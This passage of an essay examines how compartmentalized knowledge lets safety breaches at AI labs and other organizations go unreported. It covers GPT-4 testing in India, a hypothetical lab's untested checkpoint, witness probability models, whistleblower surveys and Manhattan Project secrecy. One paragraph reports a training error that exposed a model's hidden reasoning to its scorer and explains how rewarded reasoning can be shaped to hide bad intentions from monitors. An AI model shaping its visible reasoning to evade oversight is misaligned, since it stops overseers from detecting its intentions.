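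The scattering of facts among employees explains GM's failure to act in the early years better than in the last two. DeGiorgio had signed off the change, though he said he didn't remember doing it. When GM settled with federal prosecutors for $900 million in 2015, it admitted that some of its staff had understood the danger by about spring 2012. GM still didn't tell the regulator until February 2014, and the recall came late.

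### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft says that the board's procedures date to 2021 and that the two companies used them to review GPT-4. Several people connected with OpenAI say that Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 on the public in India without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told The New York Times in June 2024, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased, and he had been told that Microsoft didn't have the safety board's approval. According to him, the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Fortune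 (2023) reported that users in India appear to have encountered a hostile Bing chatbot months before it made headlines in America.

In 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied in 2024 that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. But in May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board evaluated it. She said the model wasn't a huge risk but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

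The sworn testimony makes it more likely that the test happened than Kokotajlo's second-hand account did alone. Microsoft's statement about earlier models may also be true of the earlier years, if Microsoft later switched an existing chatbot to GPT-4. A user in India, or an OpenAI employee reading the user's complaint, could hardly have told which model was answering. To recognise a breach, someone had to know both which model was answering and what the safety board had approved.

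OpenAI's directors knew neither fact. Windows Central, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that one independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had attended. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of work by the Journal's reporter Keach Hagey, adds that Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. According to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), Toner also said the directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched.

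Directors outrank everyone else at a company, but these directors knew only what management chose to tell them and what they happened to hear. In this case a staff member supplied the missing fact, but only because they knew it and were talking to the right director.

In the same lawsuit, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described something that looks more like deliberate splitting. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman wrongly told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered no. If she is right, anyone relying only on Altman's word would have believed the lawyers had approved the exception, and the lawyers would have had no reason to correct a claim they hadn't heard.

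### A late discovery at Anthropic

Labs can also depart from their own training practice without anyone noticing. Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning a model writes before it answers hidden from the software that scores its work. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes it less useful to people looking for signs of bad intentions. In April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that an error had given the scoring software access to the reasoning in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models.

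Staff could miss this error because an engineer who sets up a training task may not know why the reasoning has to stay hidden, and a safety researcher who relies on the reasoning has little cause to inspect the code for each task. The public knows about the error because Anthropic found and published it, so we can't infer from this case how many similar errors labs have missed.

### Splitting up the people who join the facts

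A lab can guard against breaches that no single employee sees in full by giving one team the job of putting the facts together. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work on areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in separate existing teams. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

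An OpenAI spokesperson denied part of this, telling ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out that both sides agree the work has separate owners.

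TNW's main objection was that no single team now has the whole picture. Suppose Larch made the same change. Its biology lead concludes that Juniper could help someone plan an attack with a pathogen, but that suppliers would refuse to sell them the materials. Its cyber lead finds that Juniper can break into suppliers' ordering systems and rates this as ordinary fraud. Each assessment is reasonable, but the two together describe a much greater danger. Under the old structure, the leads would probably have discussed their findings at the same weekly meeting.

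TNW also set out the case for the change. Colleagues can send warnings to a central risk team and then forget about them, and the team's members may write assessments of systems they rarely work with. A biologist who sits with the engineers will hear about a new training stage sooner. At Larch, that might have been enough to get checkpoint 74 tested. TNW added that in August, after the reported change, OpenAI still slowed the release of its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities.

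Much therefore depends on whether Jain's leads bring her their doubts and half-finished results, which would let her put the facts together. With only their conclusions, she'll be in much the same position as the NASA managers who read that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

### Collective knowledge in law

American courts have had to decide what a company knows when each employee knows only part of the facts. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, which a federal appeals court in Boston decided in 1987. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports at the time.

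The trial judge told the jury to add up what the employees knew, an approach called the collective knowledge doctrine. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction and upheld the conviction. "Corporations compartmentalize knowledge," the judges wrote, and they reasoned that a company shouldn't escape liability just because it had divided the information among its staff.

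The doctrine is narrower than it sounds. The crime required the bank to have acted wilfully, and the court pointed to evidence that individual employees knew the withdrawals were reportable and that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty. It did not infer intent by combining what innocent employees each knew.

Later courts have mostly resisted going further. In a 2004 securities fraud case, *Southland v. INSpire*, a federal appeals court in New Orleans looked for a guilty state of mind in the officials responsible for a false statement, and refused to infer one from the combined knowledge of all the staff. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington set aside a verdict that a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, had made false claims to the nuclear regulator, because the jury had been told it could combine the employees' knowledge. The judges objected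 that this could make a company liable for fraud even if no employee knew the claim was false. Prosecutors can still use the doctrine in some criminal cases, and a federal judge in California let them rely on it against the utility PG&E after a gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno.

If a statute punished labs for knowingly deploying an untested model, a court that followed the Boston decision could combine the evaluators' knowledge about checkpoint 61 with the product team's knowledge about checkpoint 74 and conclude that Larch knew the model was untested. If Larch were charged with fraud for falsely certifying that it had tested the model, a court that followed the Washington decision would look for a person who knew the certificate was false, and in the accidental version nobody did. Either way, a prosecutor would first need a reason to ask Larch for both teams' records.

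## How much do compartments lower the chance of a witness?

Compartments reduce the number of witnesses to a joined breach far more than the number of witnesses to a single-fact breach. A simple model shows why, and how quickly the chance of a report falls as access narrows. Nobody has published measurements of the model's inputs for any AI lab, so the numbers here are illustrative and aren't estimates for OpenAI or Anthropic.

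### The model

Suppose Larch has grown from 400 staff to 2,000, and let N be the current number of staff. To recognise a particular breach, an employee has to see m separate facts. Each employee sees any one fact with probability p, and seeing one fact doesn't change their chance of seeing another. The chance that a given employee sees all the facts is then pᵐ, and the expected number of witnesses is N·pᵐ.

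In the example of the untested checkpoint, m was 3. If p is 0.5, one employee in eight sees all three facts, which gives 250 witnesses. Not every witness will report what they saw, so let r be the probability that one does, and set it at 0.02. The probability that a given employee sees all m facts and reports them is then r·pᵐ, and the probability of at least one report from a staff of N is 1 − (1 − r·pᵐ)ᴺ.

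| Chance of seeing any one fact (p) | Breach with one fact | Breach with two facts | Breach with three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 witnesses; over 99.9% chance of a report | 500 witnesses; over 99.9% | 250 witnesses; 99% |
| 0.2 | 400 witnesses; over 99.9% | 80 witnesses; 80% | 16 witnesses; 27% |
| 0.05 | 100 witnesses; 86% | 5 witnesses; 10% | 0.25 witnesses; 0.5% |

From the top row to the bottom, p and the expected number of witnesses to a single-fact breach both fall by a factor of ten, which still leaves 100 witnesses. The expected number of witnesses to a three-fact breach falls by a factor of 1,000, to 0.25. At that level, there is a 78% chance that nobody at Larch sees all three facts, so the chance of a report would be only 22% even if every witness were certain to report.

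Hiring more people hardly helps. Larch would need 128,000 staff to get from 0.25 expected witnesses back to 16 without widening access. Reducing the number of facts a witness has to find would help much more. If Larch notified all staff which checkpoint they were using, an employee would have to discover only two facts, and the chance of a report at p = 0.05 would rise from 0.5% to 10%.

### How many witnesses report?

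Surveys of ordinary workplaces suggest that r is far higher than 0.02 if telling a manager counts as a report. The Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) found, using a 2011 survey, that 65% of American workers who said they had observed misconduct had reported it. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023), which covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries, put the figure at 72%. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which drew on 1.2 million responses from 98 companies, put it at half.

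Most of these reports never leave the company. In the American survey, only 18% of those who reported misconduct ever went outside, or about 12% of everyone who had observed it. Employees made 56% of their first reports to their own supervisor and 3% to someone outside. Reporting to a supervisor may work well for a colleague's false expense claims, but it's much less useful if the supervisor's bosses decided on the breach.

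Raising r from 0.02 to 0.12 increases the chance of a report on a three-fact breach from 27% to 85% at p = 0.2, but only from 0.5% to 3% at p = 0.05. Even if r is 0.65, the chance at p = 0.05 is just 15%. Encouraging staff to speak up therefore raises the chance of a report far more in a fairly open lab than in a tightly compartmentalized one.

People can also see misconduct without recognising it. The Ethics Resource Center asked workers whether they had observed misconduct and, separately, whether they had seen any of a list of specific kinds. More than twice as many said they had seen something on the list as answered yes to the general question. An AI lab's promises are less familiar than rules against theft or harassment, so some employees who see all m facts probably won't realise that they add up to a breach.

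### Access is correlated

In practice, an employee who sees one sensitive fact is much more likely to see others, because access depends on role. Suppose 100 people at Larch see everything about Juniper and the other 1,900 see nothing. The average p is still 0.05, but a three-fact breach has 100 witnesses instead of 0.25, and the chance of a report is 87%.

That estimate is too optimistic, because the 100 people with full access are likely to include those who decided on the breach and others whose careers depend on them. If each person had only a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would fall to about 10%. So the number of people with full access matters less than whether any of them was uninvolved in the decision.

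Evidence about whether senior people speak up is mixed. In the American survey, 80% of managers who observed misconduct reported it, compared with 54% of other employees. But in the *Global Integrity Report* from EY, the accounting and consulting firm, 43% of board members admitted having concerns about misconduct in the previous two years that they chose not to report, compared with 19% of employees. Both results could be true, because the American figures cover only people who had seen misconduct, while EY's seem to cover everyone it asked, and board members may have had more concerns. Neither result separates senior people who witnessed a decision from those who made it.

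### Colleagues talk

Employees can combine their partial views. Suppose Larch's staff eat lunch in 400 fixed groups of five and tell each other everything. With p at 0.05, the chance that at least one person in a group knows a given fact is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chance that a group knows all three facts is 0.23 cubed, or a little over 1%. On average, between four and five groups would know all three, which makes about 23 witnesses and raises the chance of a report from 0.5% to 36%.

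The real effect would be smaller because people tend to eat with their own team, whose members mostly know the same things. Five evaluators comparing notes will learn little about what the product team installed. Conversations between teams help most, and compartments are meant to prevent them. OpenAI's reported rule for o1, that people could discuss it only with others who had access, would have stopped most of these conversations.

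### Suspicion and fear

An employee may also report a suspicion before she has all three facts. If two are enough to worry someone, about 14.5 people at Larch have grounds to speak up when p = 0.05, compared with 0.25 people if all three are needed. If they were as likely to report as full witnesses, the chance of a report would be 25%. But people are probably more hesitant when they aren't sure. If r is 0.005 for people with only two facts, the chance is about 7%. Reports based on suspicion also include more false alarms, since two of the facts will often turn up when the third is innocent. Managers who receive many false alarms may stop taking such reports seriously.

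Fear of retaliation reduces r. In the American survey, 74% of workers who felt they could question management without retaliation reported the misconduct they observed, compared with 51% of those who feared retaliation. The fear is often justified, since 46% of those who reported misconduct in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative survey said they had suffered retaliation. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its employees at will, that those employees could lose large future payouts, and that the company's reporting channels run through its own legal team.

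Fear can also reduce p, because nervous employees ask fewer questions and avoid searches that leave a record. Suppose a security drive at Larch halves p from 0.2 to 0.1. The expected number of witnesses to a three-fact breach falls from 16 to two, and the chance of a report falls from 27% to 4%. If the drive also makes people anxious enough to halve r, the chance of a report falls to 2%.

Retaliation sometimes leads workers to report outside their company instead of keeping quiet. *Whistleblower Protection* (Harned, 2014) lists the reasons American workers gave for reporting externally, and 40% said they had suffered retaliation after first reporting internally.

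The model also treats each witness's decision as independent, but people consider what they expect others to do. In a 2005 survey that the Ethics Resource Center cites, 24% of those who kept quiet said they had thought someone else would report. With 250 witnesses, each has good reason to think so. The model therefore probably overstates the benefit of having very many witnesses, though the error is small when there are only one or two.

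### Adding designated witnesses

Larch could instead give a few people access to everything and make it their job to check. If there are w of these designated witnesses, and each reports a breach with probability q, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − q)ʷ. With three witnesses and q = 0.3, that is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Tightening the compartments for everyone else or splitting the breach into more pieces doesn't change this result, because the formula doesn't include p or m.

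At r = 0.02, Larch would need about 53 ordinary witnesses to reach the same 66%. To get that many witnesses to a three-fact breach, it would have to let each of its 2,000 staff see about 30% of all such facts. Giving three people full access is a much smaller security risk.

The weak point is q, which I set to 0.3 only as an example. The formula also assumes that the three decide separately. If they all report to the same executive and would all give in to the same pressure, they effectively count as one person, and the chance drops to 30%.

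### Grimes's model of conspiracies

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate a leak rate from real cases to show that a secret such as a faked moon landing would have come out long ago. He assumed that each participant has the same small chance each year of revealing the secret, deliberately or by accident, and that a single leak exposes it.

If λ is this leak rate and N people take part, the yearly rate of exposure is φ = 1 − (1 − λ)ᴺ, and the chance the secret is out after t years is 1 − e^(−φt). Grimes estimated λ from three scandals by assuming the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each one came out.

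| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

He used the lowest rate, about four leaks per million people per year, to favor the conspirators. Even at that rate, a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. About 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure.

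The highest rate is 60 times the lowest, so the model is almost useless for predicting what would happen at a lab. If all 2,000 people at Larch shared a secret, the chance of it coming out within five years would be 4% at the lowest rate and 86% at the highest.

Readers soon found a mathematical error as well. In a comment on the journal's site titled *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that some of the curves showed the chance of past exposure falling as conspirators died, which is impossible because a past exposure can't be undone. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the formula for groups whose size changes. His main results stood because they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

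For very large groups, the formula's answer also depends on the unit of time, because φ can never exceed one per unit. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) reused essentially the same leak rate but counted in weeks. He calculated that a conspiracy of 886,640 drug-company staff would have a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks. Counting in years, the same group would take just over three years to reach that chance. For a group the size of an AI lab, the choice of unit makes a negligible difference.

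A more serious problem, raised by Robbins (2017) in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, is that the 30,000 people Grimes counted in the PRISM case were the agency's entire workforce, from the director to the janitors. Grimes did this deliberately to keep λ low, and he accepted that only people who know enough should count. If 300 people knew about PRISM, the leak rate for each of them was 100 times his figure.

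Grimes's choice of cases biases his estimate in the opposite direction, upward, because all three secrets came out and nobody knows how many others haven't. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, made this objection and added that the cases are too different to yield a common rate. The Tuskegee researchers, for instance, published their work in medical journals. We can't tell which bias is larger, so the true rate could be well above or below Grimes's.

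Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the three scandals had not taken part in them. That is a problem for a theory of conspirators, but it makes the cases more relevant to AI labs, where the hoped-for witness is also an employee who discovers what others have done. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's bad forensic science, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, which they ignored. Under the witness model, there had been a report by 1992, six years before the public learned of it.

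### What labs would have to measure

The leak rate for a whole workforce depends on both how many employees know a secret and how willing they are to leak it, so counting leaks can't show how much compartments matter. A rate of four leaks per million employees per year could mean that one employee in 5,000 knows the secret and 2% of them leak it each year, or that one in 100 knows and 0.04% of them leak it. Wider access would increase leaks far more in the first case.

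To estimate p, a lab could list the facts that would reveal a breach of each safety commitment. Its permission records would show how many employees can open the evidence for each fact and how many can open all of it. The lab would need both counts because an average would not distinguish 100 people who see everything from 2,000 who each see a little. Access logs would show who had opened the evidence. Neither source records what employees learn in conversation, so the lab could also ask a random sample of staff which checkpoint the evaluators had tested and which one the staff themselves were using. It could publish the resulting percentages without giving rivals useful information.

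Estimating r is harder, because it requires the number of witnesses who kept quiet. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post, notes that many companies in other industries publish statistics on the outcomes of internal reports. Those statistics would give the number of reports but not the number of silent witnesses. The post also quotes an AI company insider who didn't know the company's reporting procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. After a confirmed breach, an independent investigator could interview staff in confidence about what they had known and whom they had told. One case wouldn't be enough to estimate r well, because even if r is 0.02, there is a 13% chance that none of 100 witnesses would report. Labs would have to pool their results over several years.

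The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports employees who raise concerns, has been running an anonymous survey of staff at six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The survey covers what concerns they could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. The answers may help estimate r, though respondents don't have to name their employer and AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies. They will help less with p, since employees can't list facts they don't know exist. AIWI has also studied six named whistleblowers from AI and other technology companies, all of whom had tried internal channels first. Those cases can't show how many colleagues knew the same facts and said nothing.

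## What did Manhattan Project workers know?

Most of the roughly half a million people who worked on the Manhattan Project, the US programme to build the atomic bomb, didn't know they were building one. The project applied the need-to-know rule. Many workers found out what they had been building on 6 August 1945, when the government announced that it had bombed Hiroshima. The known objections to using the bomb came from the small minority who knew what the project was for.

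### Groves's rule

Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and wrote that people should learn whatever their own jobs required "and nothing else". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, quotes this passage and describes the compartmentalization regulations, which required managers to organise staff into small teams and to stop each team from inspecting or discussing the others' work.

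Civilian agencies had already compartmentalized the uranium research before Groves took it over, but mainly in the laboratories. The Army extended compartmentalization to almost everything. It split up the blueprints of the production plants so that they revealed as little as possible to any one person. It told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place. Plant managers divided orders for raw materials among several firms so that nobody could easily guess the purpose from the orders.

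Rank did not entitle anyone to information. Groves applied the rule to army officers, government officials and members of Congress as well as to workers. He also claimed it improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting".

The rule had different effects at the four main sites.

| Site | Main work | What staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Separating out the type of uranium that a bomb needs | Most knew only their own task. Some had a false explanation of what their plant made. |
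| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium in reactors | Most knew only their own task. |
| Metallurgical Laboratory, Chicago | Research on reactors and plutonium | Many scientists knew the purpose but could not follow the work at Los Alamos. |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bomb | Scientists knew the purpose and discussed most of the work. Technicians often knew only their own task. |

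Groves could not hide the project's purpose from the senior scientists in Chicago, because some of them had been working on the problem since before the Army arrived. Instead, he limited what they learned next. In June 1943 he agreed with Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, that the two laboratories could exchange only data that would help the work at both. The agreement ruled out information about production reactors, weapons and timetables, and it named the people who could take part. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

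The Army couldn't hide the construction at Hanford, because it was taking people's land and its contractor, Du Pont, was bringing in thousands of workers. Government censors advised Groves that total silence in the local newspapers would attract more attention than a little harmless news. Papers near the site could therefore report on the land cases as long as they didn't reveal the site's purpose or link Hanford to the project's other sites.

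### How many people knew?

The best workforce figures come from a once-secret personnel report. The historian Alex Wellerstein used it in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) to show that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and he estimated that around 485,000 of these came before the war ended. The number of individuals may be lower, since some people may have taken more than one job on the project.

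About 20% of Hanford's construction workers left each month. If that rate was steady, the average stay was five months, which is little time to work out what a secret plant is for. Staff operating the plants at Oak Ridge left at 6.6% a month, which implies an average stay of about 15 months.

Nobody counted how many workers knew the project's purpose. In August 1945 *Life* magazine guessed that a few dozen people knew its full meaning and that perhaps a thousand others knew it involved atoms. More than a few dozen people knew there was to be a bomb. The Los Alamos physicist Ben Diven, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, thought that some hundreds of people could attend the weekly talks there. In July 1945 the Chicago laboratory asked 150 of its scientists how the United States should use the weapon. Even if 2,000 people knew, they were less than 2% of the peak workforce.

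A Manhattan Project worker's badge color roughly indicated how much they knew. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*, construction workers and junior engineers usually wore red or blue badges and learned only what their jobs required. Leading scientists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb.

Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, remembered asking at his job interview what he would be doing. The Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* quotes the reply: "No, can't tell you. Secret! Secret, secret, secret!" The calutron operators at Oak Ridge, mostly young women who had recently finished high school, watched meters and adjusted dials to run machines that used enormous magnets to separate uranium. One of them, Gladys Owens, recalled a manager saying he could train them to do the work but could not tell them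 what they were doing.

Officials also gave workers at this plant a plausible but false account of the process and its product, the National Counterintelligence Center reports. The officials warned that they were sharing it only to help the workers do their jobs. A false account can protect a secret better than silence, because a worker who thinks she has heard the secret has less reason to ask about it than one who knows she has only a partial view.

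### The exception at Los Alamos

Groves at first wanted to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory with its scientists in uniform, but he backed down after many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected. Oppenheimer insisted that scientists inside the laboratory be able to talk freely, but he accepted that this meant tight controls on contact with the outside world, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*.

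Those controls were much stricter than a normal employer could impose. One fence surrounded the technical area and another the whole community. From December 1943, censors read private letters. Until the autumn of 1944, residents could leave the immediate area only in an emergency. This isolation probably made the exception tolerable to Groves, because a scientist who learned too much had few chances to tell an outsider.

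By June 1943 Oppenheimer had written access rules that differed subtly from Groves's. Oppenheimer let staff see a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily, whereas Groves's rule would have denied them anything useful but not strictly necessary. Oppenheimer urged people to think before they spoke but did not otherwise regulate conversation.

Oppenheimer also started a weekly colloquium where scientists discussed the laboratory's problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians.

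Diven's recollection that the colloquium had no compartmentalization is slightly exaggerated, because Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge. The Los Alamos designers needed that information, since they were planning a weapon around material that other sites had yet to deliver.

### Did secrecy slow the work?

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, made the most serious complaint. He told a congressional committee after the war that compartments had kept scientists from realising that they could separate enough uranium for bombs. The scientists had failed to put two and two together, he said, "because the two two's were in a different compartment". He claimed that without the compartments, the United States could have had the uranium 18 months earlier.

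Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after about a month. He said the security policy depressed him and compared it to working "with three hands tied behind your back". Compton suggested as early as December 1942 that more responsible people should be free of the restrictions. Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller worried about poor contact with the other sites. British officials thought the Americans had already compartmentalized the work too far to run it efficiently, and found that the Americans used the policy as an excuse to withhold information from them.

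No one can check Szilard's figure of 18 months, and he disliked the system from the start. James Franck, a German-born physicist in Chicago, gave a more balanced judgement in September 1945. He said the Army had been right to be unrelenting about secrecy, but that the "stiff price" for the country was wasted talent and lost time.

Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, later described two cases in which ignorance did harm. In one, a colleague visiting Oak Ridge saw workers handling large quantities of uranium solution. The workers didn't know that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction, so Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the danger. Feynman persuaded the officers there that the plant could not be safe unless its engineers knew how the material behaved. The people who controlled that information hadn't known enough about the plant to see that the engineers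 needed it.

In the other case, young soldiers at Los Alamos did calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they solved nine in three months. Feynman thought knowing the purpose had transformed their work, but he had also taken over the group and they had found better methods, so secrecy can't explain all of the earlier delay.

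The calutrons at Oak Ridge supported Groves's case for compartmentalization. Ernest Lawrence's scientists had developed the machines, but the young operators at the site produced more with them. Kenneth Nichols, the officer who ran the site, challenged Lawrence to a production race, and the operators won. The scientists had kept stopping to investigate minor fluctuations. Operators could keep a needle steady without knowing what it measured, but knowing more about the project helps people calculate how a bomb will behave or store uranium safely.

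### What did the system prevent?

Neither Germany nor Japan got a spy into the project, although rumours reached both countries, according to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. Compartmentalization was only part of the reason, because the Americans quickly caught most of the German spies in the United States. Leaks were still common, and the project's official history records more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks that security staff traced came from carelessness or ignorance, and the National Counterintelligence Center puts the cases of possible espionage at only about a hundred.

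The system failed to keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, passed on detailed information about the bomb's design from Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist there, supplied data on implosion, the method of squeezing a ball of plutonium until it explodes. David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed on information about the bomb. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, declassified files revealed a fourth spy in 2019, the army technician Oscar Seborer.

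Groves's security staff read mail and listened to telephone calls but caught none of the spies at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). They also didn't know they had failed. An internal history written in 1944 claimed that prompt action had stopped any substantial information from getting out (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*), but its writers could judge the system only by the spies it had caught.

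In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb virtually identical in design to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier. The Department of Energy estimates that spying probably brought the test forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

Compartments seem to have limited what spies outside Los Alamos could learn. In the summer of 1943, a source code-named QUANTUM gave the Soviets secrets about gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist working on a reactor in Canada, visited the Chicago laboratory several times and passed on what he had learned. Neither is known to have delivered a bomb design. Another source, on the fringes of the project, turned down a job at Los Alamos for family reasons. His Soviet handlers regretted this, probably because he could not learn the same things from where he was.

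The weekly talks that Oppenheimer allowed as an exception certainly broadened what a scientist like Fuchs could learn, but they don't fully explain the leaks. Fuchs would have known a good deal about the design from his own calculations. He had also worked on gaseous diffusion in New York before Los Alamos, so he had belonged to two of the project's most important compartments. Greenglass, a machinist, did not qualify for the talks. Any spy would have wanted to be at Los Alamos, however strict its internal rules, because people were designing the bomb there.

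Information also passed between compartments. A scientist at Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, which was developing the calutrons, gave the Soviets information about reactors, which were being developed in Chicago. Soviet intelligence could combine reports from several sites and check them against each other, although Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass didn't know of each other's spying. By 1945 some officials in Moscow may have known more about the project as a whole than most of its engineers did.

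The secrecy itself was also a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers an atomic bomb. He wrote to Stalin to warn him that they were probably working on one.

### Congress and the president

Congress paid for the project without knowing what it was. At first Groves could draw on money Congress had already granted the War Department, but the estimate for the 1945 financial year was at least $600 million. So in February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, and in June he briefed four senators. That made seven of the 531 members of Congress, and they promised to get the money approved without revealing its purpose.

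A Senate committee chaired by Harry Truman was investigating waste in military spending. In June 1943 Truman asked Stimson about the enormous plant at Hanford. Stimson told him that it belonged to a very important secret project, and Truman agreed to leave it alone. The committee asked again in 1944, and Stimson refused.

Truman knew something about the project before he became president in April 1945. In July 1943 he told a former senator in a letter that he understood the Hanford plant to be for a secret weapon that would make a terrific explosion. Groves, in an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history archive, said that as far as he knew Truman had learned nothing about the project until he became president. Truman knew roughly what the money was for, but he couldn't check whether the Army was spending it well, which was his committee's job.

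Albert Engel, a congressman who had heard rumours of extravagance, threatened in February 1945 to oppose the next request for money unless he could inspect the sites. Stimson, with help from one of Engel's colleagues, persuaded him to back down by promising a visit. That May, Groves and Nichols guided Engel and four other members of the House Appropriations Committee around Oak Ridge for two days. The congressmen left satisfied, but they had seen what their hosts chose to show them and could hardly have audited a uranium plant in that time.

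Groves's superiors didn't get regular reports either. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, he recalled when engineers could not develop the barrier, a vital part of the gaseous diffusion plant. He saw no reason to report the trouble, because it was his problem to settle. He added that nobody in his superior's position should have allowed him so much freedom.

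According to Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon was an "open secret" among politicians and reporters in Washington just before Hiroshima. This gossip was useless for oversight because it didn't include budgets, test results or plans.

### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in early 1944. He had worked on the bomb because he feared Germany would build one first. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb programme, and he asked to go home. He left on Christmas Eve and is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds.

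Rotblat's colleagues didn't hear why he left, so his reasons couldn't persuade them. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviets, and that he had shown part of it to be false. James Chadwick, who led the British team, asked him not to discuss his real reason with anyone, and they agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had last seen in Poland.

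Other scientists stayed even as Germany collapsed. Rotblat thought that many wanted to find out whether the bomb would work and that others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Most, in his view, weren't troubled by the question. Rotblat was judging people who had made the opposite choice, and doing so 40 years later, but his account explains why people who knew the same things made such different decisions.

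### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

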